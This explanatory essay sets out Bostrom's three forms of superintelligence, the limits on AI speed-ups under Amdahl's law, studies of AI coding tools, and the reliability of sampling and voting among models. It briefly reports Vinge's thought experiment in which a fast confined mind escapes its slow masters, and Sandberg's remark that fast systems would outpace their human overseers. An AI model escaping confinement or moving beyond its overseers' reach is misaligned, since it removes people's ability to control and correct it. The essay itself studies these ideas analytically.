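# Speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence

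## Three ways to outperform human thinking

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every kind of mental work. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms it could take. Speed superintelligence thinks faster than people do, collective superintelligence combines a great many minds, and quality superintelligence thinks better.

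A mathematical problem might take one good mathematician ten years. A mind that works exactly as hers does, but a thousand times faster, would find the proof in under four days. A thousand ordinary mathematicians could in principle match that, but only if the problem splits into a thousand pieces that can be worked on at the same time. If a tenth of the work has to be done in order, because each lemma depends on the one before, that tenth still takes a year, however many people help. A more able mathematician might need neither the speed nor the colleagues, because she may see a two-page proof by a route that the others would not have noticed in the whole ten years.

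The three approaches also fail on different problems. A crowd of minds fails on work that can't be divided, but a single fast mind doesn't have this limitation. Both may fail on a problem that the original mathematician would never have solved, given any amount of time.

### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*). His simplest example is a whole brain emulation (software that copies the computational structure of a human brain) running on fast hardware. In a passage from his book quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), an emulation at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium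 of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours times a million is a little over nine hundred years of unbroken thought, or about four thousand years of ordinary office hours, so a millennium is if anything a low estimate. A system's speed-up factor, ten thousand or a million in these examples, is the number of hours of human-equivalent thinking it does in one hour of clock time.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom uses "current" to mean the early twenty-first century, and he allows that humanity today might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. In his definitions, speed and quality superintelligence only have to beat a human mind, whereas a collective has to beat every company, government and scientific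 community that now exists. A large firm therefore doesn't qualify just because it far outperforms each of its employees.

Bostrom defines quality superintelligence as a system that is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively ...". He explains "qualitatively" by comparison with the gaps between humans and other animals, and between people who have a particular cognitive capability and people who lack it. Such a mind could do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, an advantage that extra speed alone would not explain. It need not be better or faster than humans at tasks they can already do.

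Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compared improving at thinking to improving at baking. A baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. "Faster" and "better" apply fairly easily to thinking. Grace was less sure that the collective form was a third kind of improvement, because it seemed to her to be a means of being faster or doing better things, though she allowed that it might have benefits she had not thought of.

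The bakery example mostly supports her claim. Ignoring the limits of the oven, a thousand bakers make a thousand cakes in an hour, and so does one baker who works a thousand times faster. But the fast baker finishes her first cake in under four seconds, while the thousand bakers finish none until the hour is up. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists aggregation among the ways a group can outperform an individual, with a large accounting firm as the example, and the advantage there is also a higher rate of work.

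Grace concluded that a comparably fast single mind could do anything a collective can do, at least as well. She considered one counterexample, that groups bring together people with varied knowledge and approaches, and answered that a fast mind could take up varied approaches one after another. That seems right if the mind is capable of adopting all those approaches, but speed does not guarantee that it is. There is also a practical reason to keep the collective form separate, which is that software is easy to copy. A developer who cannot make a mind faster or better may still be able to run ten thousand copies of it.

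### From Good to Chalmers

The idea of a machine that outthinks everyone is older than any division of superintelligence into forms. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (reproduced in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. This would set off a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion".

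This argument doesn't depend on whether the machine surpasses people by being quicker, doing more things at once, or having better ideas. Good was aware of the difference between quickness and insight, but he didn't include it in his definition. In one of his remarks in the collection at organism.earth, he credits machines with greater speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and people with greater imagination.

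In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superintelligence while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of his own time. He called this fast-thinking kind "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like, but suggested that a dog's mind, even running very fast, would not arrive at any human insight. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence relied on the weak model, but that the strong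 one was a better guide to what would happen after superintelligence arrived.

Vinge had no separate term for collectives, but his essay treats combining many minds as a way to arrive at a superhuman mind or to build one. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. A strongly superhuman mind would probably be a "Society of Mind", made of smaller components, some of them very competent. Grace came to a similar view of collectives two decades later.

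Bostrom arrived at the three forms gradually. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence simply as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, and spent much of the article on how soon computers would match the brain's processing power. In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the website Edge's yearly question that predates the book, Bostrom (2009) already listed processing power, "qualitative" advantages and easy copying together, though he did not yet name them as three forms of superintelligence.

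A year later, in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) named two kinds of growth separately. He used Good's term "intelligence explosion" for a sequence of machines in which each is more intelligent than the one that designed it. In a "speed explosion", an idea he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, human-level AIs design faster processors, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. Chalmers considered the two logically independent, since either could in principle happen without the other. In a footnote he added a "population explosion", a rapid growth in the number of artificial AI researchers. He had thus distinguished growth in quality, speed and number four years before Bostrom's book.

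Chalmers also stipulated that an increase in speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as an increase in intelligence. By that definition, Bostrom's speed superintelligence is not superintelligence. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist sceptical of Bostrom's account, similarly found it hard to relate speed itself to any advance in a program's intelligence. He thought that pattern recognition depends on efficient and reliable retrieval from memory, and that enough parallel hardware can always supply raw speed.

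Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligence". Bostrom's general definition concerns cognitive performance, and someone who does ten years of mathematics in four days outperforms her colleagues, whether or not she is more intelligent. Wilks's point about hardware is the more doubtful part of his objection, because parallel hardware speeds up only work that can be divided, and some steps in a long proof cannot be.

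In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter set out to extend Chalmers's paper. He defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level, and a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computational resources. He asked whether the members of a simulated society could notice an explosion if everything around them sped up uniformly. His notion of speed is broader than Chalmers's, or at least less tied to one mind's pace, because more computing power can run one mind faster or run more minds.

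### Some terms from computing

Arguments about which of these gains is available, and at what price, lean on a handful of ordinary computing terms.

The steps in serial work must wait for one another, while those in parallel work can go on at the same time. Most tasks contain some of each, and the proportion determines how much extra workers can help. Grace gave the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find the answer ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would finish only slightly sooner than one person, when the luckiest or most skilled of them found it.

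Training produces an AI model, which is a very large mathematical function with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers. It changes those numbers, using examples or rewards for good results, until the outputs are good enough. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, normally without changing its numbers. Developers pay for a training run once and for inference every time anyone uses the model. The computation used to answer is called inference compute, and an operator can use more of it by letting the model work longer on a single answer or make many attempts at the same question. Very roughly, a model's ability depends on its training, while operators can choose during inference how long it thinks and how many copies run.

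An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it act. It can run code, search the web or edit files, then use the result to choose its next step, and it can continue for many steps without human involvement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems. The main score is usually the share of tasks that a system got right. A less capable system can match the score of a more capable one if it has longer to think or gets a hundred tries at each task.

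### How real systems mix the forms

Hardly anything that exists is a pure case of one form. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that corporations can perform cognitive tasks far beyond any one person, such as designing every part of a smartphone, as long as the task breaks down into many human-sized pieces. But no number of people working together can program an operating system in one minute. The essay also suggests that ten thousand average physicists probably would not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. A corporation therefore has a great advantage in number but none in speed, and its thinking is perhaps about as good as that of its best people.

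An AI service also combines quality of thought, speed and numbers, but in different proportions. Its operator runs many copies of one trained model, each copy can write faster than a person types, and the model may be better than an expert in one subject and much worse in another. The essay on corporations raises the possibility that future AI systems will combine exceptional thoughts, high speed and great numbers.

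Bostrom's terms make more sense as names for dimensions than for separate kinds of system. Every system has a speed-up factor, a number of minds at work and a level of ability, and any of these can be low while the others are high. Vinge, for example, allowed for a human-equivalent mind that ran slowly on weak hardware, with a speed-up factor below one. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence combines two dimensions, because it includes a minimum speed. A machine that could answer questions beyond any human, but took a century over each, would not fit any of his three forms. Systems can also move along these dimensions, since Bostrom expected each form to eventually be able to build the others. He therefore distinguished a form's direct reach from its indirect reach.

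Quality is harder to measure than speed, which is a ratio, or number, which is a count. Quality has no agreed unit, and as Grace remarked, it is not obvious how to multiply it by a particular factor, especially when a mind can be better in several ways.

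## What a faster mind gains and what slows it down

Speed is the easiest of the three advantages to quantify. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do nearly three hours of thinking in a second, about 1.1 years in an hour, and 27 years in a day. Because it would think without breaks for sleep or weekends, each hour would equal five working years of 2,000 hours. If it started on a problem at nine in the morning, it would have spent the equivalent of a forty-year career on it by five in the afternoon.

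The passage from Bostrom's book that Milan quotes also describes how such a mind would see the outside world. A friend drops a teacup, and the fast mind watches it fall towards the carpet for several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which is an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times human speed, somewhat less than the several hours in the passage. If the friend needs 0.3 seconds to react, the fast mind waits 50 minutes before he begins to move.

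Conversation would be just as slow. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a person's information throughput is about 10 bits a second, although the senses gather at least a billion. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A mind running 10,000 times faster than the person it was listening to would get one such answer about every 17 minutes of its own time.

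The value of extra time depends on the task. Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) separates the value of doing more in an hour from the value of finishing before something else happens. An airbag's control unit must decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, so a slower unit with better judgement would be useless. Japanese railways stop their trains when detectors pick up an earthquake, which only works if the signal reaches the trains before the shaking does. For research, Sandberg used Bostrom's idea that a discovery is worth what people gain by having it earlier than they otherwise would. By that measure, a proof that arrives after four days instead of ten years is worth about ten years of having the proof, which could be a great deal or almost nothing, depending on whether anyone needed it in the meantime.

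### Why fast parts do not make an equally fast mind

Bostrom had physical reasons for expecting large speed-up factors. Grace's summary of his chapter in *Superintelligence 5* includes two: the components of a digital mind would be ten million times faster than neurons, and they would exchange signals about two million times faster. These ratios compare single steps, so they don't directly give a mind's speed-up factor, which also depends on how many steps must follow one another to complete a thought. If a computer needs ten thousand steps to imitate what a neuron does in one, an advantage of ten million shrinks to a thousand.

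Language models show how large this loss can be. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can't compute a token until it has the previous one. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online essay written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, works out how long one token takes. Such a chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but no useful piece of work can be done in one tick. Fetching a number from even the nearest cache takes around 30 ticks. Most of a model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, any such multiplication took at least 4.5 microseconds, and one that made good use of the chip took about 100 microseconds.

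A typical model had around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to happen in order. One token therefore needed 200 multiplications in a row, which took about 20 milliseconds, so the model could produce 50 tokens a second. Each token took about 28 million ticks of the chip's clock, while a neuron that fires 100 times a second would fire twice in that time.

The figures are for that generation of chips, and the comparison with people depends heavily on the task. In the discussion below the essay, one participant equated 50 tokens a second with roughly 20 words a second, about twenty times the speed of a person typing quickly, at perhaps one word a second. Adults read about four words a second, so the model also wrote several times faster than its users could read. The same participant estimated that computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than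 people do. A language model's speed-up factor differs for each kind of work, whereas a brain emulation would have the same factor for everything it did.

The essay nevertheless concluded that models did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. It argued that a brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, while a model needed between 10^11 and 10^12 for one token, so a computer with the brain's capacity could have produced 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This is a fair comparison of hardware, but it has little bearing on how soon an answer arrives. The model wrote a page of 500 words in 25 seconds, and the typist would take more than eight minutes.

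Serving one user as fast as possible means serving fewer users overall. During those 20 milliseconds, a chip can work on a large batch of requests, because one user's tokens don't depend on another's. To answer a single user as fast as possible, an operator could run small multiplications instead. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 of them take about a millisecond, which would allow more than a thousand tokens a second. This estimate is optimistic, since the chip also has to fetch the model's billions of numbers from memory. Most of the chip's arithmetic capacity would then sit idle, and someone would still have to pay for it. Developers can also make a model faster by giving it fewer layers, but this usually makes its answers worse, so a model's speed and quality are not independent.

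How much faster specialised hardware could make a mind is disputed. An engineer who works on chips for running AI models argued in the discussion that a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in the model could run one to two million times faster than the brain. The engineer estimated that it would take about 2,400 times as much hardware as OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of the time, was rumoured to use. Another participant called this speculative, because signals would take too long to cross such a machine even at the speed of light. Sandberg's paper makes a more general version of this objection. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so parts that must synchronise every nanosecond have to sit close together. The objection doesn't rule out very fast machines, but it suggests that they would have to be small or divided into sections that rarely exchange data.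 The discussion also included an economic argument that slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon.

### When the world does not speed up

To analyse what a fast mind would gain, Hutter imagined an agent (anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them) and its environment. If both run faster by the same factor, nothing changes between them, and only a clock outside the system would show the difference. An AI that writes software comes close to this case if its code and tests run on the same faster machines, because each test result then arrives as quickly, in the AI's own time, as before.

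If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information per action, so its decisions become better informed but less carefully considered. Hutter compared this to speeding up colleagues who reply very slowly. Doing so would improve one's own output, and it would feel the same as being slower oneself.

Speeding up only the agent does the reverse. The agent has more time to think about each observation and becomes, in Hutter's words, more "reflective and cognitive", but it is also "deprived of information". For an astronomer who thinks at 10,000 times human speed and receives one new image every night, the wait between images would feel like 27 years. In the first months, she might test every explanation she knows against the old images, find errors in her earlier work and plan what to look for next. By the twentieth year, she would probably have little left to extract from the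 data. Hutter expected a faster agent to make better decisions, but he suspected a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

He left open where this limit lies, and it must differ a great deal between fields. A mathematician can work for years on what she already knows, but a doctor testing a drug against a slow disease cannot get a decisive result until the patients have had time to get better or worse, however fast the doctor thinks.

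Sandberg explains that faster instruments often wouldn't solve the astronomer's problem, because light and sound arrive at a certain rate, and a sensor that takes more readings per second catches less in each one. Suppose a million photons a second reach a camera, at random moments. At 100 readings a second, each reading collects about 10,000 photons, and chance variation is around 1%. At a million readings a second, each collects one photon on average, and often none, so a fast observer would see a dim picture that is almost entirely noise.

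Acting on the world also takes time. A large machine needs time to receive a command and more time to move, and both delays grow with its size. If a robot arm takes half a second to swing into place, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed waits 83 minutes of its own time. Engineers can't make messages much faster either, because signals in optical fibre already travel at about 70% of the speed of light. Getting an immediate answer from the other side of the Earth takes at least 0.19 seconds, which is about half an hour for the same mind and more than two days for one running at a million times human speed.

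Sandberg concluded that fast computation favours small systems working with strong signals over large systems dealing with weak, uncertain signals. Similarly, according to Grace's summary of Bostrom, a fast mind might cope with the slowness of the world by being very small or by living in a virtual world. Sandberg also pointed out that the slowest participant in an interaction sets its pace, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with each other, making it hard for human overseers to keep up. Waiting for evidence also slows a fast mind. It can always decide sooner, but deciding with less information increases its risk of being wrong.

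### Amdahl's law

These delays set a ceiling on how much a faster mind can speed up a whole project, and the ceiling is easy to calculate. Let the project originally take one unit of time. A fraction f of that time goes on work that can be sped up, and the rest, 1−f, goes on work that can't. If the first part becomes s times faster, it takes f/s instead of f, and the whole project takes (1−f) + f/s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

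S = 1/((1−f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If 90% of a project becomes 1,000 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.0009, or 0.1009, of its original time, so it runs only 9.9 times faster overall. A ten-year project would take one year of waiting and a little over three days of thinking. Even infinite speed on that 90% would not raise S above 1/(1−f), which is 10 here.

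| Share of the project that speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If a mind works ten times faster, a project takes about the same time whether 99% or 99.9% of the work speeds up. At a thousand times faster, the project finishes more than five times sooner with 99.9% than with 99%. The faster the mind, the more the project's length depends on small delays that weren't worth measuring before, such as a signature that takes a day or a delivery that takes a week.

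Amdahl wrote about computers with many processors, and Sandberg presents the law in that setting. Every computation has a critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and extra processors can't make the computation take less time than this chain. The same formula applies to a single fast mind, but the part that doesn't speed up is different, because a faster mind also speeds up the steps that must happen in order. It still has to wait for whatever doesn't speed up with its thinking, such as experiments, deliveries, other people's decisions and, in AI research, perhaps the computing power for test runs.

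Sandberg gives finding bugs in software as an example. To find a fault that appears about once a month in normal use, testers have to run the program for something like a month. A programmer who thinks a thousand times faster can fix the fault almost as soon as it appears, but thinking faster doesn't make it appear sooner. Hiring more testers does help, because many copies of the program can run at once. If the program fails only when it interacts with people or with the physical world, the pace of those interactions limits how soon the fault can be found, however fast the software is.

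The law applies to a fixed list of steps, which is a weakness in a forecast. People who can suddenly do one kind of work much faster tend to rearrange the rest. A fast mind with months to think between experiments could plan them so well that it needs fewer, or replace some with simulations. Sandberg makes a similar point about algorithms. Computer scientists expect no efficient general method for a certain class of logical puzzles, yet chip designers routinely solve such puzzles because the cases that come up in practice usually have structure they can exploit. So 1/(1−f) is a ceiling for a project that keeps its present form, and the formula doesn't show how much that form could change.

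### Two tests in software development

Software is a good place to look for this ceiling because AI tools now write much of the code, while people still do much of the reviewing and releasing. Two recent studies measured what happened, one at a company and the other across many independent projects. Neither isolates the effect of speed, because AI agents also let one developer run several jobs at once. But in both, one step became much faster than the steps after it.

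*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering productivity within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers had started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after, and subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

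The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He and colleagues removed the part of this rise due to a general trend that affected everyone, and their main estimate of the gain from AI is a factor of 1.46. The true figure could well be lower, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, and two other statistical methods gave smaller effects that were not significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. This is plausible, since output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and rose further over the following months.

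The company as a whole now produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Under Amdahl's law, we would expect a queue, and there was some sign of one. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. Mostly, though, the company changed the review process. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%.

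So the company got past the ceiling partly by doing less of the slow step. It's hard to tell whether this made the code worse. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of their changes afterwards, but that share wouldn't reflect defects nobody had found yet or code that will be hard to maintain. The company's metric also covers work only up to the merged pull request, before any customer has received anything.

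Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work while the developer watches, and agents that complete whole tasks alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did but had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Going back a year made it less likely that the comparison group was also using AI undetected.

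With all three generations combined, the gains shrank at almost every step towards a finished product. Developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before and touched 3.9 times as many files. They made 2.8 times as many commits, which are recorded bundles of changes, and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and produced only 1.3 times as many releases.

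We can use Amdahl's law to estimate from these figures how much of the work behind a release was writing code. If writing code had become 17.3 times faster and nothing else had changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that it had been only about a quarter of the work. This estimate is rough, because more lines are not the same as faster work, and AI tools may write longer code. But a quarter doesn't seem absurd for a job that also includes design, testing and review.

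Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. Suppose that the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A, and that θ is the weight of this output in the next stage. With human effort unchanged, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At σ = 1/2, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/((1−θ) + θ/A), which is Amdahl's law in different notation. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25 for software. With θ at 90%, an unlimited supply from the earlier stage would raise output tenfold under Amdahl's law but only about 2.2-fold at σ = 0.25, because extra code is a poor substitute for missing review. They acknowledge that holding human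 effort fixed is a simplification, since developers who save time on writing code can spend some of it on reviewing and releasing.

The 30% figure needs some caution because the output data come from public projects, and releases are so rare that most developers had to be left out of the estimate. It also reflects only the first two generations of tools. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these can't release software directly. However, data from four software marketplaces point the same way. The number of new applications rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish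 between these explanations.

Both waiting and gaps in AI's abilities held releases back. Demirer told Eastwood that people have to step in for certain technical tasks because AI isn't good at them. A faster version of the same AI would still leave those tasks to people.

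## What many minds working at once add

Suppose a large program has a fault that nobody can find, and an operator sets a hundred copies of a model to work on it. The copies could each search a different part of the code. They could each try to repair the whole program, in the hope that one attempt works. Or they could all read one proposed repair and vote on whether it is safe. These uses fail for different reasons, so a claim about the power of large numbers may be true of one use and false of another.

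### Dividing a task

Dividing work creates extra work. If everyone on a project must keep up with everyone else, n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Suppose each person works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it with each colleague. The hours left for the task itself are

n × (40 − (n−1)/2)

This total peaks at 820 hours, when about 40 people do the work of about 20. Beyond that size, each newcomer takes up more of the others' time than he or she contributes, and at 81 people meetings fill the whole week.

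Real organisations use departments and managers so that most pairs of people never have to talk, but decisions then have to pass through the hierarchy. Grace remarked in *Superintelligence 5* that companies, governments and academic fields are slow compared with the people in them. A shop employee can stop a thief at once, but the company decided how to handle theft months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures.

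Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, gave the best-known warning about team size in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from the people who were doing the work. A larger team also has to communicate more, and some of the remaining tasks can't be divided. The law is about projects that are already late, and a project that starts with a larger team may well finish sooner.

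Economists often summarise all these losses in research with one number, the stepping-on-toes exponent λ. If N researchers work at once, their joint output grows as N^λ. A hundred researchers do a hundred times the work of one if λ = 1, but only ten times as much if λ = 0.5, because they duplicate one another's results or compete for the same ideas. Thinking faster doesn't cause these losses. At λ = 0.5, ten researchers who think ten times faster do about 32 times the work of one ordinary researcher in the same period, compared with ten times for a hundred ordinary researchers, provided that nothing outside their heads slows them down.

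λ is hard to estimate for science as a whole. In the discussion below Grace's notes, one participant reported counting significant advances in four published lists and finding that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, which at face value would put λ near zero. But the participant hadn't published the data, and a physicist in the same discussion suggested that earlier scientists had already done the easy experiments. The first experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) were fairly simple, but within a few years a publishable one was extremely difficult. Measuring λ requires comparing larger and smaller numbers of researchers facing the same problems, and two centuries of history can't provide that comparison.

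### Problems that resist division

Amdahl's law takes the indivisible share of a task as given. Better organisation can reduce this share in many projects, but computer scientists believe that some problems don't divide efficiently however well the work is organised. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles.

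Formally, a problem with an input of size N counts as parallel if a circuit can solve it with a width that grows no faster than some fixed power of N and a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of log N. Width is roughly the number of simple operations going on at once, and depth is the number that must happen in order. Adding a million numbers is parallel in this sense. One worker would need 999,999 additions in a row, but half a million workers can each add one pair, then a quarter of a million can add pairs of the results, and so on until only the total is left after 20 rounds.

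Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no such circuit exists. One of their examples is Rule 110, eight simple rules for updating each cell in a row based on its own state and its neighbours' states. Finding a cell's state after many updates seems, in general, to require working through them. Predicting the motion of many colliding particles is similar, because each collision changes which particles meet next. Liu and colleagues conjecture that answering mathematical questions and making long sequences of decisions are also inherently serial.

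All this assumes that some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps aren't parallel. Nearly all specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Even if it's true, large numbers of workers could help more than the sudoku example suggests. The theory is about the hardest cases, and as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a parallel method might handle most of the cases that people meet, or give a good enough approximate answer. The theory also rules out only a drastic reduction in depth, such as from a million steps to a few hundred. A method that used a thousand processors to finish ten times sooner would be compatible with the theory and very useful.

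Language models have the same limit, because a fixed number of layers allows only so many dependent steps per token. A model gets more steps by writing out its reasoning, since each new token can build on the earlier ones. If a problem needs ten thousand tokens of reasoning in order, ten thousand copies can't solve it by writing one token each at the same time.

### Trying many times

Repeated attempts don't require a task that can be divided. Each copy works through the whole problem, in order if necessary, and the group succeeds if any one copy does. Let p be the probability that a single attempt is correct. One attempt fails with probability 1−p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

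coverage = 1 − (1−p)^k

If p is 1%, 100 attempts give 63% coverage and 300 give about 95%. When p is small, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p attempts, so a one-in-a-million chance needs about three million. With enough hardware, all the copies can run at once and take no longer than a single attempt.

Under this formula, extra attempts help only if p is above zero. An average success rate can hide this by combining problems that a model sometimes solves with problems that it never solves. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at half the problems in a set, and never at the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula predicts 99.5% coverage after 50 attempts. Actual coverage is 50%, and more attempts would not raise it. Language models do gain coverage from repeated sampling in practice, but how much depends on how p varies across the problems.

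Extra attempts also help less if they can all fail for the same reason. If every copy relies on the same manual, and the manual has a 50% chance of containing an error that ruins the answer, coverage can't rise above 50%. Giving some copies a different source would help more than adding copies.

Finally, finding the correct answer among the wrong ones takes a verifier. A computer program can check every line of a formal mathematical proof. Software developers can run tests, but a faulty program may still pass them. Even a small error rate in the verifier matters when correct answers are rare. If 1% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these along with 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong.

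*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4% of the test's multiple-choice questions, but nobody could use that coverage. A majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 98.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because if each question had four options, 15 independent random guesses would include a correct one 98.7% of the time.

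### Pooling judgements

One advantage of voting is that it doesn't need a verifier. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem applies to an odd number of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the voters must be equally reliable, better than chance and independent of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 is right about 75% of the time, and one among 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and a vote among 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. A success rate of 1% can be enough when a good verifier checks repeated attempts,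 but voters with that success rate would almost always choose the wrong one of two options.

Independence is the condition that AI models are least likely to meet. Suppose N voters are each right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between two voters being right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes, which measures how much that share varies by chance:

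p(1−p)/N × (1 + (N−1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, as Condorcet's theorem requires, but if ρ is above zero, it never falls below p(1−p)ρ. N correlated votes have the same variance as N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent ones, which is always less than 1/ρ if ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.2, a thousand voters are equivalent to slightly fewer than five independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this loss with nine language models from seven model families. The models judged questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, using items that people had already labelled 100 times each. The panel was worth about two independent votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44 by the formula above. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as weighting accurate judges more heavily, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy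 and what independent votes would have reached.

Copies of one model will usually be even more alike, because they share the same training and differ only in their instructions and the random choices made while writing. If a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly nine times out of ten, and the other 30% correctly one time in ten, a single answer is right 66% of the time. A vote among many copies almost always returns the model's more common answer, so it is right 70% of the time, and adding more copies does not improve on this. On the 30% of questions that the model tends to get wrong, adding copies makes a wrong result more likely.

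### What copying changes

Human teams have some of these problems for reasons that don't apply to software. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, digital minds have several advantages in working together. Their operators could copy them at will, and the copies could have closely matching goals. Some kinds of AI could share memories. Bostrom also expected people to be able to edit digital minds cheaply and without destroying the original, so an organisation could test a change on one copy before applying it to the rest.

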